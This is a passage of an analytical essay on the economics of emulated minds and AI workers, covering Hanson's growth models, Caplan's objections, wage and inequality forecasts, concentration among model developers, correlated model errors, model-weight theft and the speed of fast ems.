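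The relevant price is that of a whole machine worker, which better software also lowers. If chip prices stay flat but every two years programmers halve the hardware that each machine worker needs, the equation gives growth of 42 percent, almost the same as in Hanson's case. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. On those figures, Hanson's rate of price decline is too slow for office work.

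The outlook for physical work is less certain. A machine plumber needs motors and hands as well as a computer, and Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than AI. If thinking becomes cheap but physical work does not, the economy would fall somewhere in the middle of the table.

### Whether output could double every month

*The Age of Em* projects much faster growth than the 1998 model, with a working estimate that the economy doubles every month. Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib, called growth this fast Hanson's "single craziest claim".

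The book gives two arguments for the number, and Caplan quotes both. The first starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week. If it took ten times longer, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second argument is based on history. Growth became much faster when people took up farming, and again with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

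Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might slow an em economy down, and so might shortages of natural resources or good locations. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson answered that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. Obstacles may have delayed farming and industry, but people overcame them, and a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might quickly dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. Caplan replied that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that Hanson was applying growth theory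 mechanically to a situation it was never designed for. He thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, even if ems did arrive.

Caplan is right that there is little evidence for a doubling time of one month. A printer that copies itself still needs someone to supply it with plastic, metal and electricity. The historical pattern contains only two jumps in the growth rate. Hanson used it in 1998 to project the next jump, and his median date for the start of one-to-two-year doubling was around 2025. The world economy shows no sign of that yet. The growth model doesn't support a one-month doubling time either, since its main example gives 18 months.

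But Caplan's position requires a strong assumption too. In Hanson's equation, the growth rate fails to double only if machine workers hardly get cheaper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) studies the bottlenecks directly by supposing that robots and AI do all work for free. Growth is then limited only by how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. If power stations need two years to produce enough to pay for their own replacement, including the steel and machinery that go into them, the economy can't double every month, however many workers it has.

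Hanson's later forecasts are a little more cautious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a roughly decade-long transition within the next few centuries, after which the economy "may double every few months or faster".

The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, also points out that measured GDP growth can slow even while productive capacity, in the ordinary sense, accelerates. Statisticians weight each product by its current price, so a large supply of goods whose prices have fallen almost to zero adds little to GDP. An economy could therefore fail Hanson's test because of how GDP is measured, even while its productive capacity grew rapidly.

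### Losing jobs one at a time

In the simplest version of the model, machines become able to do every human job at the same time. To relax that assumption, Hanson built a second version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered from those where people have the smallest advantage over computers to those where they have the largest. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more of the range, and people crowd into the jobs that remain.

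While computers are still far from doing every job, wages rise, because cheap computers in some jobs make work in the others more valuable. Wages start to fall when the share of jobs left to people shrinks faster than output per person grows. In Hanson's example, jobs are lined up from people's smallest advantage over computers to their largest, and the advantage is three times larger three quarters of the way along the line than one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing 25 percent of jobs to doing 75 percent in four years.

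His equations also determine human wages over those four years, although he doesn't calculate them. Output per person rises to 2.25 times its starting level, and the share of jobs left to people shrinks to a third. The human wage is proportional to both, so it falls to 0.75 of its starting level.

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec 2021) makes a similar distinction within single tasks. Automating some steps of a complex task increases the demand for human work on the other steps, while automating the last step reduces it. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that automation is harmless, since a worker's pay may be highest just before the last step is automated.

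Wages need not collapse if there is always harder work for people to do. In Hanson's version, wages can keep rising if people's advantage over machines grows without limit, and fast enough, as tasks get harder. That advantage is limited if machines match the best humans at everything. Wages can also fall before machines reach that level, if automation releases workers faster than investors build the capital that would make them productive elsewhere.

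### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in January 2025, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones and any new ones that might appear. He guessed that human wages had roughly a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Subsistence is the minimum a person needs to stay alive.

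Barnett argues that wages could fall in the short run if AGI workers multiply much faster than factories and roads, because each worker would have less capital to work with. If labour has an exponent of 0.6 in the production function, ten times as many workers with no new capital would reduce the wage to about 40 percent of its old level. But AGI would also help build factories and invent things, so Barnett thinks wages might well hold steady or rise for many years.

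Barnett's long-run argument is that an economy can keep adding workers and machines, but no investment can increase some resources, such as land. Better technology has made up for this since the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows down, adding workers will lower wages, as it did for most of history.

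In a human economy, wages stop falling at subsistence because workers who earn less starve, which makes labour scarcer. AGI removes this floor, so wages could fall to the cost of powering the machines. By then, land that could grow a person's food might earn more as a site for computers, and the person's wage might be too low to outbid the computers' owners.

Economists often answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett replies that the principle guarantees people something useful to do, but not a wage they can live on. He is right, because it sets no lower limit on the terms of trade.

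A better objection is that Barnett should count AI as capital. More capital raises wages in his equation, and power looms and trains also replaced workers without making labour worthless. But whether the machines still need people matters more than whether we call them capital. A loom needed an operator, and cheap cloth created jobs elsewhere. Barnett's AGI, by definition, can also do the operator's job and the new jobs. History is a good guide to the period before such AGI, when some work is still too physical, too tightly licensed or too sensitive to mistakes for machines to do, and many people might earn well by supervising them.

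In their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would reliably raise growth and lower labour's share of income, but that wages could still rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

Suppose first that there is no scarce land, so that doubling all workers and all capital doubles output. Capital earns 40 percent of income, and each worker uses $200,000 of equipment. A worker's yearly wage then equals the yearly return on $300,000 of capital. If a machine worker also costs $300,000, adding millions of them leaves wages unchanged, because investors provide each one with the usual equipment. The effect is like that of many immigrants arriving with their savings. If a machine worker costs only $30,000, investors buy machine workers instead of equipment until each worker, human or machine, has $20,000 of it. Wages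 fall to about 40 percent of their old level, and the return on capital roughly quadruples.

Suppose landowners receive a tenth of all income. If workers and capital both multiply a million times on the same land, wages fall to a quarter of their old level, provided technology stands still. A fourfold improvement in technology would cancel the fall. This makes Barnett's long-run argument look weak for any period in which people are still inventing things, unless land's share of income grows a great deal. His 1 in 3 chance for the next 20 years must therefore depend mostly on cheap machine workers multiplying faster than equipment.

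The direction of technical change can hurt people even without either problem. Factories run entirely by machines could become so profitable that nobody wants to invest in tools that people can use. Human workers would be as able as before but would have less and less equipment. But wages would rise if tools for people improved about as fast as the automatic factories.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

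In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages, though not about their share of income. In his model, once developers have worked out how to replicate a kind of work, a given amount of it takes a fixed amount of computing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics is too.

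As computing becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottlenecks. An hour of human work is then worth what the computing it saves could have produced. Suppose one hour on a chip adds $2 to output. If replicating an hour of a surgeon's work takes 50 chip-hours, the surgeon earns $100 an hour. Someone whose hour of work takes five chip-hours earns $10 an hour. People may still do all the work in some supplementary jobs, but these jobs pay less than it would cost to automate them, because otherwise someone would automate them.

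These wages stay constant while the economy grows with its supply of computing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. All human brains together would then contribute less than one part in 10^25 of the total computing power.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce just what such people used to produce. If they were earning less than that outside, the move would increase the economy's total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so they can't have been earning less. The proof covers workers as a group, so wages in some trades could still fall sharply.

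It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the logic fails if the zone without AGI needs other finite resources, such as farmland, since it would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. His conclusion differs from Barnett's on this point, and Barnett's assumption seems more realistic for the very long run. Restrepo responds that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these resources as well as their labour, so wages and rents together would still rise.

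Hanson's and Restrepo's models differ in how much an extra computer is worth. In Hanson's, the same money buys more computers each year, and diminishing returns make each one less valuable, so wages fall with the price of computers. In Restrepo's, output grows in proportion to computing, so each unit of computing keeps its value and wages hold steady, but only once software has stopped improving. If developers found a way to do the surgeon's work with 25 chip-hours instead of 50, the surgeon's pay would halve.

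The transition to this state could be gradual or abrupt. If computing power is the limiting factor, firms automate a task only when they have chips to spare for it, and Restrepo finds that wages change gradually. If chips are plentiful but the necessary algorithms don't exist yet, people who do the last tasks that machines can't do earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as an algorithm can do their work.

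### Jobs that only people can do

Some customers may want a human waiter or violinist no matter how good the machines are. Hanson allows for this by keeping the exponent on human labor at 0.05 instead of letting it drop to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, but human wages rise with the economy again, because people as a group receive a fixed share of the fast-growing output.

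Their wages could still fall for a couple of years first. Under Hanson's assumptions, a fifth of people would hold such jobs when machine workers arrived, and the others would move into them as their own pay fell. His equations imply that wages would roughly halve over two years, by which time everyone would have moved. Wages would then grow by about 30 percent a year and regain their old level within another two and a half years. This calculation is not in his paper, and it assumes that anyone can switch to a job such as waiter or violinist whenever they want.

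Whether people would keep spending even 5 percent of their money on human work is the subject of Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), in which Trammell first shows how strong the case for it can be. He imagines a person whose satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose a consumer can get up to ten units of satisfaction from what machines provide and at most one from human services. If machine goods multiply without limit and human services don't, the consumer ends up spending nearly everything on human services, because a thousandth car adds almost nothing while another concert is as enjoyable as ever. A weak preference for human work could therefore be enough to keep labour's share of income high.

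Trammell doubts that it will. Besides human work, beaches, historical artefacts and patented products would also be scarce. Rich people might also spend without limit on philanthropy or on contests such as lawsuits and wars. And enjoying a human performance takes time, so if machines offer something far more absorbing, people may skip the concert even when the ticket is free.

His main reason is that inventors keep creating new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their money on songs. A thousand years later, songs are still a tiny part of the economy, because people found other things to want. Forethought applies the same reasoning to brands. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, even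 though nobody can copy its identity. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

This is an argument from analogy, and Trammell grants that people might never prefer anything to watching Lionel Messi. But a few highly paid athletes would have little effect on everyone else's wages. Barnett also expects people to distrust AGI with management and government for some time, which would reserve those jobs for humans, but only while the distrust lasted.

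### Income without wages

A falling wage makes someone poor only if the wage is all they have. Hanson notes that human incomes could rise rapidly in his model if people kept a constant fraction of the world's capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owe. Consider a person who earns $60,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments when machine workers arrive, and who reinvests enough to keep the same fraction of all capital. With Hanson's growth rates, the person's income in constant dollars would be roughly:

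| Years later | Wage | Income from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $61,000 | $76,000 |
| 6 | $7,500 | $149,000 | $156,500 |

After a short dip, this person is far richer than before and has little reason to work. A neighbour with the same job but no investments has an income of $7,500 one year and even less the next.

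In his exchange with Hanson, Caplan objected to the talk in Hanson's book of humans being sidelined. He asked whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves. If ems or other machines respected people's property, people would live off income from it in a very rich economy. Barnett is broadly optimistic for a similar reason, and adds government welfare and charity as possible sources of income.

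The comparison with shareholders works for humanity as a whole, but many people own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to get richer relative to everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour were productive only in combination. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, an extra hammer is worth less and an extra worker is worth more, so accumulation by the rich raised workers' pay. Machines that can swing the hammers would remove this limit on inequality.

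Economists disagree about how much machines have already shifted income from workers to owners. The economist Brent Neiman and a colleague found that labour's share of income generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest, and concluded that firms were replacing workers with machines. Other economists attribute some of the decline to rising rents on housing and to changes in how statisticians count software and research. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* identifies the underlying quantity as how strongly firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms then use 20 percent more equipment per worker, they spend a larger part of their budget on machines and labour's share falls, but if they use only 5 percent more, labour's share rises.

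Full automation would make that response as strong as possible, and people's incomes would then depend mainly on what they owned when full automation began and how much of their income they saved. Trammell and Patel forecast that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors will end up controlling "all the galaxies". Governments could prevent this by taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

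## Large groups of copies descended from a few originals

The growth models count digital workers but don't specify whose minds they are. Hanson told Horgan that most ems in his em economy would descend from the few hundred humans who turned out to be most productive as ems, and that he was already too old to be one of them. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he writes that most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Trained AI in 2026 comes from far fewer sources than that, though for different reasons.

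### Why so few people would be copied

The best contract lawyer has only so many hours, so thousands of slightly worse lawyers also find clients. Copying removes this limit. Suppose Carol's copies each draft 103 contracts a year, Dan's copies each draft 100, and the hardware for each copy costs $12,000 a year. Dan's copies have to charge $120 a contract to cover their hardware. Carol's can charge $119 and each still have about $250 a year left over. A 3 percent advantage, which would hardly matter between two human lawyers, therefore gives Carol's copies the whole trade.

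In the Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson treats ability at a task as a random draw from a bell curve and uses the spread of present wages to convert it into productivity. He estimates that the best of 10 billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average. This person would be four to five times as productive as the median, but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best and 5 percent more than the third. Even under the fiercest competition, the best clan of copies can keep the value of its lead over the next one. Hanson calculates that it could take this as 20 extra minutes of leisure a day.

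The calculation assumes that the best of 10 billion people can be found and agrees to be scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so early employers could choose only from the few people who volunteered for that at the peak of their careers. The first clans would probably be much worse than the best possible ones.

A clan can also select through training, by training a hundred copies of Carol in slightly different ways and then copying only the best one. Hanson writes that ems therefore want productivity to vary a lot among trainees but very little among workers. The clan with the most copies can afford the most training, because it spreads the cost over more of them. A newcomer with equal talent but few customers would have to charge more or train less.

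Clans that start early have other advantages. Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that ems might prefer to deal with the few hundred types of people they had come to know over a lifetime, so an em from an unfamiliar clan would have to be noticeably better to get hired. *Variations*, a chapter of his book, predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital, partly because employers learn which clans are best at which jobs. But Hanson thinks the gains from moving first shrank with each past transition, from foraging to farming to industry. He also expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better than the mid-career volunteers, so an early clan could still lose its trade to a more adaptable one.

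Hanson expects hundreds of clans, rather than one, by analogy with consumer goods. He cites data on 1,171 American brands of food and sporting goods, where a few firms held most of the market in most categories but no brand had more than 75 percent. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way, and guesses that no clan would hold more than a third of the total. The analogy is loose, since brands survive partly because customers have different tastes, and someone who needs a contract checked may not care who checks it. A more plausible reason to expect many clans is that the best person for one occupation, such as law, is rarely also the best for another, such as plumbing.

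### Copied teams and the cost of sameness

Employers may also copy whole teams. Hanson had this idea in 1994 and called the results "team families". In the book, ems in trades that need many workers are created as a team, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. Team members tend to be similar in age but to differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. If a group already works well together, the members of each new copy don't have to get used to one another. Copying teams would also help some people who are not the best at anything, because a slightly weaker engineer trusted by the rest of the team might be copied with them.

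Mixed teams would partly make up for the lack of varied ideas in a large family of copies. Hanson argued in his book that most innovation has come from many small improvements and that this would remain true for ems. Caplan, who checked the book, thought this pattern should reverse because ems are more alike than humans are. Hanson replied that he had "no idea what he is thinking here". Caplan may have meant that a million copies of one person would tend to notice the same small improvements, so most of their discoveries would be duplicates. Copies in different jobs would still see different problems, so duplication would be a smaller loss than the number of copies suggests.

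Clans would also have to limit copying, or their members would undercut each other and never recover the cost of training. Hanson expected some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make, while others might rely on informal understandings. Either way, the surviving clans would be large groups used to acting together, which matters for politics as well as prices.

### Whether employers would copy the most docile people

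Caplan accepted that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people, but he expected them to pick a different group. In his Econlib review, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's predictions about how ems live would be wrong, because he draws them from the behaviour of ordinary people. In another Econlib post, Caplan concluded that the difference between ems and other AI would be "modest", and that talking about ems' love lives was silly.

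Hanson asked Caplan to test this on five random pages of the book. Caplan picked out 23 claims and judged the book 80 percent wrong. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four claims that he thought Caplan had misread or couldn't judge, and counted disagreement on 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Half of those 12 disagreements came from Caplan's view that ems would have no real personality. Without those six, the book would be 31 percent wrong by Caplan's standards. The result therefore depends heavily on which people get copied.

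Hanson's main reply is that competition favours whoever produces the most, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. The Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* responds to a similar worry from the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, Hanson points out that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind can find hidden problems, and that people who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but notes that historians still find it useful to compare modern people with the American, French and German men who worked 68 to 75 hours a week around 1820 to 1850.

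Caplan replied, again for Econlib (2016), that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He added that having few originals makes threats more practical, because an owner of ten thousand copies of one person knows almost exactly what each can do. A slave owner without that knowledge will set some quotas too high and then have to punish people for failing. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan gave a simpler reason for choosing docile originals: an owner spends nothing on forcing them to comply.

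Hanson then summarised the research on slavery in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*. He found little emphasis on docility in studies of hiring or past slave markets. Psychologists class docility under passivity, which is associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. Owners who needed skill or initiative from enslaved people often let them keep some income and control over their work. But Hanson also reports that buyers in the American South paid more when the seller guaranteed that the person would not run away. That looks a lot like paying for docility, and it supports Caplan more than Hanson acknowledges.

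Neither economist calculates how much productivity an employer would lose by selecting for docility, but Hanson's figures on selection allow a rough estimate. If docility and ability are unrelated, an employer who considers only the most docile tenth of humanity has 1 billion candidates instead of 10 billion, and the best of them is about 8 percent less productive than the best person overall. For the most docile thousandth, the loss is nearly a quarter. Employers would probably accept the smaller loss if it made supervision easier, but extreme docility would have to save them a great deal to be worthwhile. If docile people also tend to be less able, as Hanson suspects, it would have to save even more. This favours a somewhat docile workforce with recognisable personalities, closer to Hanson's picture than to Caplan's.

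In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that if the first scans kill the people scanned, anyone who is not scanned by force must expect good treatment. This protects ems only at the start. As Hanson notes, if the law allows slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

Caplan's account of what employers want fits trained AI better than it fits ems. A developer can train a model to follow instructions and keep adjusting it, instead of searching for a person who is both brilliant and obedient. The training may not work as intended, but the developer isn't limited to a fixed population of candidates.

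### How many model families there are

If a family means the successive versions of one developer's model, trained AI has far fewer families than Hanson's few hundred clans. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists five main families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama and its successor Muse, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. That makes about nine families, or perhaps a dozen with smaller ones such as Amazon's Ergo. The count includes only families that compete near the top, and some do more of the work than others.

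The number is so small partly because one model can work in many trades. Em employers need one original for law and another for plumbing, since nobody has time to master everything. A developer can train a single model in law, programming and medicine and sell it to customers in all three.

The leading closed models are better than the open-weight ones, but not by much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, a ranking that combines many tests, were closed and the next four were open. A common measure of the gap is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four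 months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

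Even a gap of ten months is a weaker advantage than Carol's 3 percent, because nobody can train Dan to match her talent, whereas rival developers do reach the level of last year's best model. If AI stopped improving at the level of the best humans, the followers would catch up within months and the leader would lose its advantage in quality. Any remaining concentration would have to come from the cost of training or from control of the computers.

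### Two companies and the world's computing

Control of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would end the year above 5. Together they were taking about 30 percent of the computing added worldwide in 2026. Based on contracts already signed, he expected that share to rise to 40 to 50 percent in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever buys the newest ones gains computing power faster than these shares suggest. If the trend continues, Dylan Patel expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing by late 2028.

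That would require the two companies to take 70 to 80 percent of the computing added in 2028, and Dylan Patel was unsure whether they could. They would have to outbid everyone else at several times the usual price, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much. Regulation that kept their best models off the market would reduce what they could afford. Other firms also own much of this computing and rent it to them. But if they succeeded and divided it equally, each would have 35 to 40 percent of the year's new computing. Hanson thought no em clan would exceed a third, which is slightly less.

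Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the number of AI workers a leading developer could run at a given level of ability grows roughly tenfold a year, because the developer's computing grows four- to fivefold a year while the computing needed for that level falls to about a third. Starting from an illustrative 10 million, the number would pass a billion in two years. He thought it very plausible that by the end of the decade a single developer would have more AI workers than there are people on Earth. He added that the number means little for now, because present models can't yet do a whole white-collar job.

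On the podcast, he gave two reasons why this concentration might persist even without further improvement in the models. First, training has economies of scale, so a small rival pays far more per customer for the same skill. Second, if models learn from the work they do, the most widely used model learns fastest. Em clans have the first advantage but little of the second, because Carol's copies can't merge their memories into one improved Carol.

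### Firms staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel had already described what such advantages might do to companies in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which assumes that descendants of language models can do basically anything a person can. He gave only a 25 percent chance that his description of how such firms will work was roughly right.

The essay begins with the idea that Google could have a million copied engineers with the skills and judgment of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, its most celebrated programmers. Because the cost would be spread across so many copies, the firm could give each one expertise that no employer would pay for in a single person, such as doctorates in every relevant field and close knowledge of all the company's code. Like Hanson, Patel expects firms to copy successful teams, and he imagines copies of a proven group starting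 a thousand projects at once.

Patel expects even more change in management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports passed up through many people. An AI in his position could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned. Computing power for the most important decisions would be the scarce resource. Patel thinks it could be worth paying $100 billion a year to let the central AI simulate how regulators or competitors would respond to its plans.

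Firms like this could also reproduce. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that a company consists of people, and nobody can copy them or the culture they have built up. If the staff are software, an owner can copy the whole organisation, try variations and keep the ones that work.

Patel then asks whether the first fully automated firm would take over the economy. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because hiring people and negotiating contracts every day would be expensive. Firms grow larger when coordinating work inside them costs less, and copies of one mind could coordinate at very low cost. But in Coase's theory, a firm's size depends on how the cost of working inside it compares with the cost of buying from outside, and AI should lower both. If a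 supplier's and a customer's negotiators can settle a contract in seconds, the two companies have less reason to merge. Patel's argument holds only if the savings are larger inside firms, which is plausible if copies trust each other more than they trust outsiders, but he doesn't show it.

The essay itself gives a different reason to doubt that one firm would own everything. Following Branwen, Patel argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which companies get from profits and losses. Planning may be more efficient in the short run, but a very large firm can pursue its own idea of what customers want long after they have stopped wanting it. Critics of central planning similarly argued a century ago that an economy with a single owner would have no market prices for valuing its machines. Patel concedes that faster feedback might let firms grow much larger before this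 becomes a problem. He also warns in a footnote that shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the AI running the company was serving them, because it would know everything while they would know as little as they do now.

Competition can correct a firm's mistake only if customers can buy from a competitor that hasn't made the same one. When a few model families do most of the work, competing firms may be running the same model and so make the same mistakes.

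### When copies make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, comparing 349 models on one set of tests, 71 on another and 20 on judging résumés. Each question given to the 71 models had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they guessed at random. Two related models from Meta, one built on the other, agreed in 97 percent of such cases. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so better models may not bring more variety.

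As a result, asking several models doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

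Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people in a crowd of forecasters, the usual figure is 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth when its members are equally accurate and someone averages their answers:

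equivalent independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million are worth only 1.3. A large crowd of people with a correlation of 0.2 is worth five. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since even excellent forecasters are surprised by the same events, so the comparison may exaggerate how alike the models think.

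These studies compare different models, whereas copies of one model have identical parameters and must share every misconception that training left in them. Copies working from the same information should therefore agree at least as closely as the models in these studies do. Randomness in word choice produces some variety, as do different instructions, tools and documents. That variety can be enough to catch a slip, but a second copy is a poor check on a mistaken belief. Ems would have a milder version of the problem, because copies of one person keep learning separately for years.

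For AI no more capable than the best humans, this limits what adding copies can achieve. A million copies can search a million documents or test a million drugs, and laboratory results will correct their mistakes. On questions that only judgment can settle, such as whether a plan is wise, adding copies soon stops helping. Limiting AI to human-level ability also does not protect against a mistake that millions of copies make at the same time.

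### Stealing a mind

Thieves could also copy an uploaded mind. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might torture millions of copies into working in hidden places, and the torture would leave no physical evidence. Uploads might refuse to travel over a network without strong encryption, and some might prefer bodies with skulls that could self-destruct. Hanson was less worried in *The Age of Em*, where he wrote that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, citing operating systems whose core is provably secure. Caplan disagreed. Hanson also expects in the book that some ems would let anyone copy them, but that most would fear theft because it could expose their secrets and cost their clan its investment in training.

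Stealing a trained model's weights has the same economic effect. The thief gets everything the developer paid for in training and pays only for hardware. In his essay, Patel predicts that such property will become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, he writes, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it without stealing them.

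Hardware limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Someone who can rent only a thousand chips can run only as many copies as those chips support, and the more of the world's computing power two companies control, the harder it is for anyone else to run a stolen model at scale. Stealing a model that is already on sale also gives the thief only a few months' lead over the free alternatives. Stealing an unreleased model could give a much longer lead.

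Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, doesn't require a break-in. Patel uses the word for a firm making smaller, specialised versions of its own AI, but a competitor can do much the same by paying for access and recording the answers. The result is an imitation, like the language model trained on a diary, and it may fail on questions that the recorded answers don't cover. A developer can make this harder by limiting what customers see, but customers must still receive the answers they pay for.

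Rivals could distill an em clan's skills only slowly. A rival could have its own ems work beside Carol's copies and learn by watching, as apprentices do, but they would learn at the speed of a human mind and would still lack her talent. To get her full skill, the rival would have to steal a copy of Carol, who would keep her memories and object to the theft. A thief who takes an AI model's weights, by contrast, may get a worker that does whatever its new owner asks.

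## Fast and slow minds

Someone with enough hardware to run a thousand copies of an emulated mind, or em, could instead run one copy a thousand times faster. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If the hardware for an em at human speed rents for $10,000 a year, the hardware for one at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, rents for $10 million a year. The kilo-em does 1,000 years of thinking in that time, so each year of its experience still costs $10,000.

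The rule is plausible because brains are slow and highly parallel. A neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second, while a computer circuit performs billions of operations, so one processor can simulate many neurons in turn. Doubling the number of processors halves the number of neurons each has to simulate, so the emulation runs twice as fast. Adding processors stops helping when the neurons can't be divided up any further, or when signals take too long to cross the computer.

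Memory needs make it hard to save money by running ems slowly. The LessWrong memo estimates that an em needs most of its chips just to store its synapses. A slow em has as many synapses as a fast one, so slow ems would be cheap only if operators could keep them in inexpensive storage and load each one in short bursts. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their experience, which suggests he expects storing an em to cost little compared with running it.

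If the rule holds, running ems faster does little for economic growth. A kilo-em costs as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about as much work, and only the total amount of labour matters in Hanson's growth model. In the book, Hanson calls it a myth that fast ems would greatly speed up growth.

### How the world seems to a fast mind

Subjective time is clock time multiplied by speed. A kilo-em would experience some familiar delays like this:

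| Event | Clock time | Time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay on a long-distance connection | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| A person's answer to a question | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A drive across a city | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
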